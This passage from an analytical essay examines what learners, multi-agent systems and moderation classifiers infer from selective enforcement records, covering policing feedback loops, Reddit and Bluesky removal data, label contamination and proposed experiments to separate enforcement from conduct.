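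A model of the enforcer's motives can also help, but relying on one is risky because the records alone can't show whether it is right. In the invented example, 29 records per 1,000 people could reflect a detection rate of about 5% or 100%. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that an inspector who is paid by results and doesn't care about crime will choose the lower level because it takes less effort. For inspectors who strongly want to reduce crime, the authority can induce only relatively high levels. A learner that assumed the first kind of inspector would infer that 57% of people commit the act, while one that assumed the second kind would infer 3%.

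### A learner that directs enforcement

When the police use the inferred values to decide where to patrol, the learner's errors affect the data it receives next. In the urn model, allocating patrols in proportion to discoveries doesn't correct an uneven start, even if crime rates are equal. That model had no deterrence. Adding the choice model changes the result, and the change depends on how the learner uses the records.

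Suppose the police in the two districts with equal tastes have enough officers for detection probabilities that add up to 55%, and each year they divide the officers according to a learner's forecast. The first learner forecasts that violations will match last year's records. The second tries to infer how much residents want to commit the act. It adds the expected penalty back to the value it infers from the records but doesn't correct for detection, then forecasts the violations it would expect without any policing. The third corrects for both the penalty and detection. The table shows the heavily policed district's share of the officers.

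| | Records as forecast | Penalty added back only | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| After one year | 76% | 92% | 50% |
| After two years | 60% | 94% | 50% |
| After three years | 53% | 95% | 50% |

The crudest forecast approaches an even split, because heavy policing deters so many people that the district's records fall. The second learner has a more sophisticated theory of human behavior, but it moves the officers in the wrong direction. When a district has many records even though people there face a large penalty, the learner infers that residents must strongly want to commit the act. The district then gets more officers, which strengthens the inference the next year.

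The crude forecast does well only because the penalty is severe. With a penalty of 0.4 instead of 4, the heavily policed district's share would fall from 90.9% to 90.3% in the first year. Trials of hot spots policing found small average effects on crime, so real deterrence may be too weak to help much.

A learner that directs patrols has one advantage over an outside researcher because the police can log where it sent them. If officers go where they are sent, the log supplies the part of the detection rate that depends on where they patrol, but it doesn't show how closely they search there.

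Feedback can also preserve an enforcer's priorities. If the IRS trained a learner on ordinary audits that had focused on overclaimed credits, and let it choose the next ones, most findings would be about credits, which would then justify the same focus. The IRS avoids this in its main scoring system by training on random audits, but it still has to decide whether overclaimed credits or hidden business income matters more.

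## Agents and classifiers trained on sanctions

Researchers have trained game-playing agents on punishments, and text classifiers on comments that moderators removed. These systems learn a good deal about what gets punished. But very few of the experiments could show whether a system treats differences in enforcement as differences in disapproval.

### Simulated agents

Vinitsky and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, gave each agent a classifier that predicts what the group will punish. The agents trained it on the sanctions they observed and got an extra reward for punishing in line with its predictions. In one game, berries of each color grow faster when more of the field is that color, so the group does best by planting only one color. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on a shared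 rule than groups without it. Every agent could see every sanction. The agents chose whom to punish, so enforcement may have been patchy, but Vinitsky and colleagues didn't control how patchy it was.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) had agents forage for berries, one kind of which poisoned them after a delay. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when others punished them for eating it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further because it gave agents more practice at punishing. The game marked every agent that broke a taboo, so detection was certain and equal for all. Even so, a learner that took punishment as a sign of harm would have wrongly concluded that the second berry was harmful.

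The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) assume that most others follow a shared set of rules and infer what those rules are. Suppose an agent expects others to pass up fruit 90% of the time if a rule forbids picking it, but only 30% of the time if there is no such rule. Seeing them pass it up three times multiplies the odds of the rule by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. These agents learn from compliance and violations they observe directly, so the experiment doesn't involve a detection probability.

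None of the three studies tests selective enforcement. Köster and colleagues come closest to separating punishment from harm, but they change the rule rather than the chance of getting caught.

### Language models among strangers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a language model as a newcomer in a simulated café or shop where the other agents follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. The model has 200 steps to run its errands and infer the rule, then has to follow it in new situations. The experiment tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The best finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes.

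The models sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned for it, but they learned little from sanctions on others, and fine-tuning hardly helped. This suggests that models may also learn little from enforcement records, which consist entirely of sanctions on others.

In NormGym, a red cross appears over an agent immediately after every violation, so seeing an act go unpunished once proves that it is allowed. A model that became very good at this game could have learned to treat any unpunished act as allowed, an inference that fails with arrest records.

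*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used a community of language models that discuss exam questions and answer a newcomer with "No response" whenever it breaks their rule. The community also had habits that it didn't enforce. In one case the rule required a particular symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Models that followed the real rule better also copied more of the unenforced habits, even when the researchers penalized the copying. Drawing the model's attention to sanctioned behavior reduced the copying but didn't eliminate it.

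Here too, every breach by the newcomer led to a sanction. The models had trouble telling common behavior from compulsory behavior even under perfect enforcement, so they would probably not do better if most breaches went unpunished.

### How removals become labels

The older work on classifiers uses real enforcement. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) used removed comments to work out which norms Reddit's moderators were enforcing in 2016 and 2017. The researchers saved comments as people posted them and checked each one a day later. Reddit replaced the text with "removed" if a moderator or moderation bot had taken the comment down, and with "deleted" if the commenter had withdrawn it. The researchers left out the deleted comments.

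They also discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove a comment's replies along with it. This left 2.8 million removals from 100 large subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number of random comments that were still online after a day.

The classifiers' average F1 score was 71.4%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed, with recall, the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged:

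F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the test comments were removals, so a classifier that flagged every comment would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The result is therefore much weaker than it sounds, although such a classifier would be useless for comparing norms.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues then ran all 2.8 million removed comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each subreddit would also have removed the comments that others did. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers agreed, and three annotators read typical comments and named the norms behind the removals. Eight norms held almost everywhere, and Park and colleagues later used them to measure violations. Another 21 were specific to groups of subreddits and 15 to single ones. Some communities removed comments that merely said thank you. The annotators couldn't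 identify any norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined.

Hostility toward Muslims and immigrants appeared as a violation in only one group, made up of three subreddits, and the paper concludes that most of Reddit doesn't treat it as one. The data don't establish this. Moderators elsewhere may have tolerated such comments, but they may also have missed them or removed them too rarely for a pattern to emerge. The paper also warns about "passive norms", which leave no removals because nobody has broken them yet, so a forum where nobody posts spoilers would look the same as one that permits them.

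### Violations labeled acceptable

A comment that stays online is labeled "not removed" whether a moderator approved it or nobody read it. Park and colleagues estimated that 6.25% of the comments left online in nearly the same subreddits at that time were violations. At that rate, a training set with 10,000 removed comments and 10,000 surviving ones would have about 625 violations among its "acceptable" examples.

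This contamination doesn't explain most of the classifiers' errors. If every removal was correct, a perfect classifier would flag all 10,000 removed violations and the 625 missed ones. The 625 would count as mistakes under the labels, but the classifier's F1 would still be 97%. Missing context, inconsistent moderators and the limits of a simple word-based model probably lower the real classifiers' scores far more.

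Uneven contamination does more damage to what a classifier learns. If moderators miss the same share of every kind of violation, removal rates are proportional to true violation rates, and the classifier still ranks comments correctly. If they miss some kinds more than others, the ranking is wrong too. Let *q* be the share of a certain kind of comment that moderators remove, and *r* the share of all comments they remove. With equal numbers of removed and surviving comments in training, the odds that the classifier should give to a removal are

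[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)]

These odds exceed 1 only if *q* > *r*, so a classifier with the usual 50% cutoff flags the kinds of comment that moderators remove more often than average, which are not the same as the kinds they object to.

In a hypothetical subreddit, moderators remove 5% of all comments. They object equally to spam links and coded insults, but they remove 40% of the links, with the help of a filter, and only 2% of the insults, because they don't notice the rest. A classifier trained on equal numbers of removed and kept comments should score a spam link at 93% and a coded insult at 28%. It would flag the links and pass the insults, yet appear to perform well when tested against further decisions by the same moderators.

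### Crossmod

Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues built the subreddit classifiers into a moderation tool, *Crossmod* (2019). It combines their outputs to flag comments for moderators, so a community can use moderation decisions from elsewhere on Reddit. Four moderators reviewed comments from two very large subreddits, and Crossmod's recommendations matched their judgments 86% of the time.

The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments that Crossmod flagged, yet 98.3% of those comments were still online. A new dataset that used removal as its label would have marked nearly all of them acceptable. The 98.3% figure exaggerates how much moderators normally miss, because the sample came from existing threads that no longer contained the comments removed earlier. Moderators may also be stricter when a researcher shows them a comment than when they have hundreds more to review.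 Still, a classifier trained on removals found many violations that the same kind of moderators had left online, so the missed violations in its training data hadn't taught it to ignore them all.

### Language models trained on the same removals

Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, used the 2016 and 2017 removals to fine-tune small language models on 15 subreddits. Half of the comments had been removed. The best small model matched the moderators' decisions on 77.9% of test comments, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that was given the subreddit's rules but not its removals. Averaged over the small models, agreement ranged from 60% in r/AskReddit to 91% in r/changemyview.

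In r/changemyview, people award a "delta" to whoever changes their mind. The small models flagged for removal some comments that misused the delta and that moderators had left up. Moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data, so Zhan and colleagues judged that the models were right and the moderators had missed these comments. The test still counted the models' decisions on them as errors.

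Models trained on one community often work in others. One trained on r/nba, a basketball subreddit, agreed with 80% of the moderators' decisions in r/movies. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan et al., 2025) combined models trained on seven subreddits and reached an F1 of 0.72 on 30 others. This suggests that the communities share norms, but they may also share blind spots, such as similar keyword filters, and testing one community's removals against another's can't distinguish shared norms from shared blind spots.

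Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, examined which phrases classifiers trained on moderators' removals had learned to associate with removal. They trained a separate classifier for each subreddit and scored short phrases one at a time. A standard fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.81, while ChatGPT reached 0.70 when given the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given its rules. The removals therefore contained information about moderators' standards that the written rules didn't, which is the main argument for learning from sanctions.

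But some of that information was misleading. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 neutral sentences containing the word "mod", and 16 of the 60 classifiers they tried flagged all 50. Moderators often remove complaints about moderators, and these classifiers had apparently learned to flag any mention of them. In 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned a "mod" had been removed. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that those communities really do have little tolerance for the subject.

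The 90% figure needs correcting because the dataset contained equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, while moderators typically remove about 5% of comments on Reddit. At that rate, odds of 9 to 1 in the balanced data correspond to odds of 9 to 19 in the subreddit, or a removal rate of about 32%. Moderators would therefore leave up most comments that mention "mod", and a classifier that flagged all of them would be much stricter than the moderators whose decisions it was trained on.

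### Removals that other moderators reversed

Removals can also be wrong. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation decisions from 24 mostly political subreddits that publish their logs. The logs record approvals as well as removals, so researchers can distinguish comments a moderator accepted from those no moderator saw. This makes "approved" a far better label than "still online", although the logged comments are still a selected group.

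Moderators contradicted each other in about one case in seven. Bots took 44% of actions, and when a bot acted first and a person last, the bot had usually removed a comment and the person had restored it. One bot meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren". If nobody had noticed, the comment would have entered a training set as an example of what the community forbids. Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't separate bots' removals from people's, so their classifiers learned from both.

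In around 40% of the log, moderators removed or restored whole threads at once, so whether a comment in those threads was removed or restored is little evidence of what it said.

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on a sample with equal numbers of approvals and removals, taking the last decision in each case as correct. The best model's F1, averaged over the two outcomes, was 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute and 0.51, about the same as random guessing, on cases where they had disagreed. The models were given the community's rules but no record of its past decisions, so a model fine-tuned on those decisions might have done better.

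The accuracy of the labels also depends on how long researchers wait before collecting them. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky's moderation service reversed 206,724 of its own labels on posts. The median delay before a reversal was about a day for self-harm labels, 12 to 15 days for rudeness and intolerance, and more than six weeks for spam. A dataset frozen after 24 hours, like the one from Reddit, would have kept most of these mistakes.

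### Showing a model past decisions

Current language models can learn from a few examples in the prompt instead of thousands in training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares instructing a model with Bluesky's written policy to instructing it with posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The researchers labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand. The table shows results for 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which they judged to be violations.

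| System | Guidance | Violations caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | | 12% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 67% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 | Past decisions | 67% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 67% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 | Past decisions | 92% | 31% |

The models learned from Bluesky's moderation system, which caught about 12% of violations, yet the models caught most of them. The sample contained only about 27 violations, so the exact percentages are uncertain (Bluesky's share is about three posts), but the gap is large.

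The choice of examples probably helps explain why the models didn't reproduce Bluesky's low detection rate. The researchers gave them ten typical moderated posts for each kind of violation, so common kinds didn't outnumber rare ones. The examples of safe posts came from verified organizations such as universities and news outlets, not from posts Bluesky had left online. Among 1,000 unmoderated posts chosen because they resembled moderated ones, the researchers judged 34.6% to be violations. If the safe examples had come from that group, about a third of them would have been violations labeled as safe.

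The models had also already learned a notion of harm in earlier training, so the experiment shows that past sanctions can guide a capable model, but not that the sanctions alone taught it what to flag.

Past decisions also help a model name the right rule. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), adding similar earlier cases raised one model's score for exact decisions by 5 to 22 percentage points and a second model's by much less.

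### Moderation systems that learn from their own decisions

Once a trained model starts to moderate, its decisions can become the next training data. Suppose moderators in the invented subreddit review only the comments the classifier flags. It flags all of the spam links and none of the coded insults, so moderators remove every link and no insults. The data for retraining the classifier would then contain no removed insults. In a single round, the removal rate would have risen from 40% to 100% for links and fallen from 2% to zero for insults, with no change in what people post or what moderators object to.

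*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system with a loop of this kind and a safeguard against it. The system compares each new post with a library of earlier cases and decides the outcome by a vote among similar ones. Twenty senior moderators labeled the first cases, and the library then grows from the system's own logs. People check a sample of labels from each batch of logged cases before the batch can enter the library.

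The check will catch a system that is often wrong, but it can miss one that overlooks rare violations. The first cases required more than 95% agreement between annotators. If the same threshold applies to the logs and 2% of posts are violations, a system that missed every violation would still agree with the reviewers 98% of the time and pass. Reviewers would do better to measure agreement separately on the posts they consider violations, though they would need a much larger sample to find enough of them.

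### An experiment that would separate enforcement from conduct

None of these experiments varies enforcement while holding conduct fixed. In the agent studies, either every breach is punished or the agents decide how much to punish, and the Reddit studies rely on the moderators' actual decisions. Rafael Jiménez-Durán's experiment with randomly reported tweets changed enforcement for comparable content, but it measured the company's response, not what a classifier would learn from it.

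NormGym would need only a small change. Its other agents follow scripts, so researchers could replay the same movements in every run and change only which violations get a red cross. The agents already wear shirts in three colors, and some of the game's rules apply to only one color. Suppose a rule binds everyone, but the game punishes half of the violations by agents in red and 5% of those by agents in blue. A newcomer might conclude that the rule applies only to agents in red. But a newcomer who watched 20 violations by agents in blue would have a 36% chance of seeing none punished (0.95^20). A careful learner would therefore stay undecided about whether the rule also applies to agents in blue, and the experiment would show whether language models do the same.

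For text, researchers could start with posts in which people have labeled every violation, then remove some of the violations. Suppose the data contain 1,000 violations of each of two kinds. The researchers remove 200 of each kind in one version, and 350 of one kind and 50 of the other in a second version. Both versions start with the same posts and have 400 removals, so any difference in what a model learns must come from the pattern of enforcement. If the model only reproduces removal rates, its odds of removing a violation in the second version should be about ten times as high for the heavily enforced kind as for the other.

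Further versions could test the repairs, one by applying inverse-probability weighting to the removals and another by adding labels from a small random sample of surviving posts. To study feedback, the researchers could use each model to choose the posts that reviewers see next. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes three ways for an insurer to choose claims that would also work here: take the most suspicious cases, sample at random, or sample at random with a higher probability for more suspicious cases. The third resembles the Adaptive Bin Sampling that Henderson and colleagues proposed for tax audits.

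This design can't capture deterrence because the posts never change. A platform could study deterrence by randomly assigning whole communities to heavier or lighter moderation and having annotators label samples of all submissions, including those moderators later remove. It could then see how both conduct and the removal records responded, and check what a model trained on each community's removals had learned.
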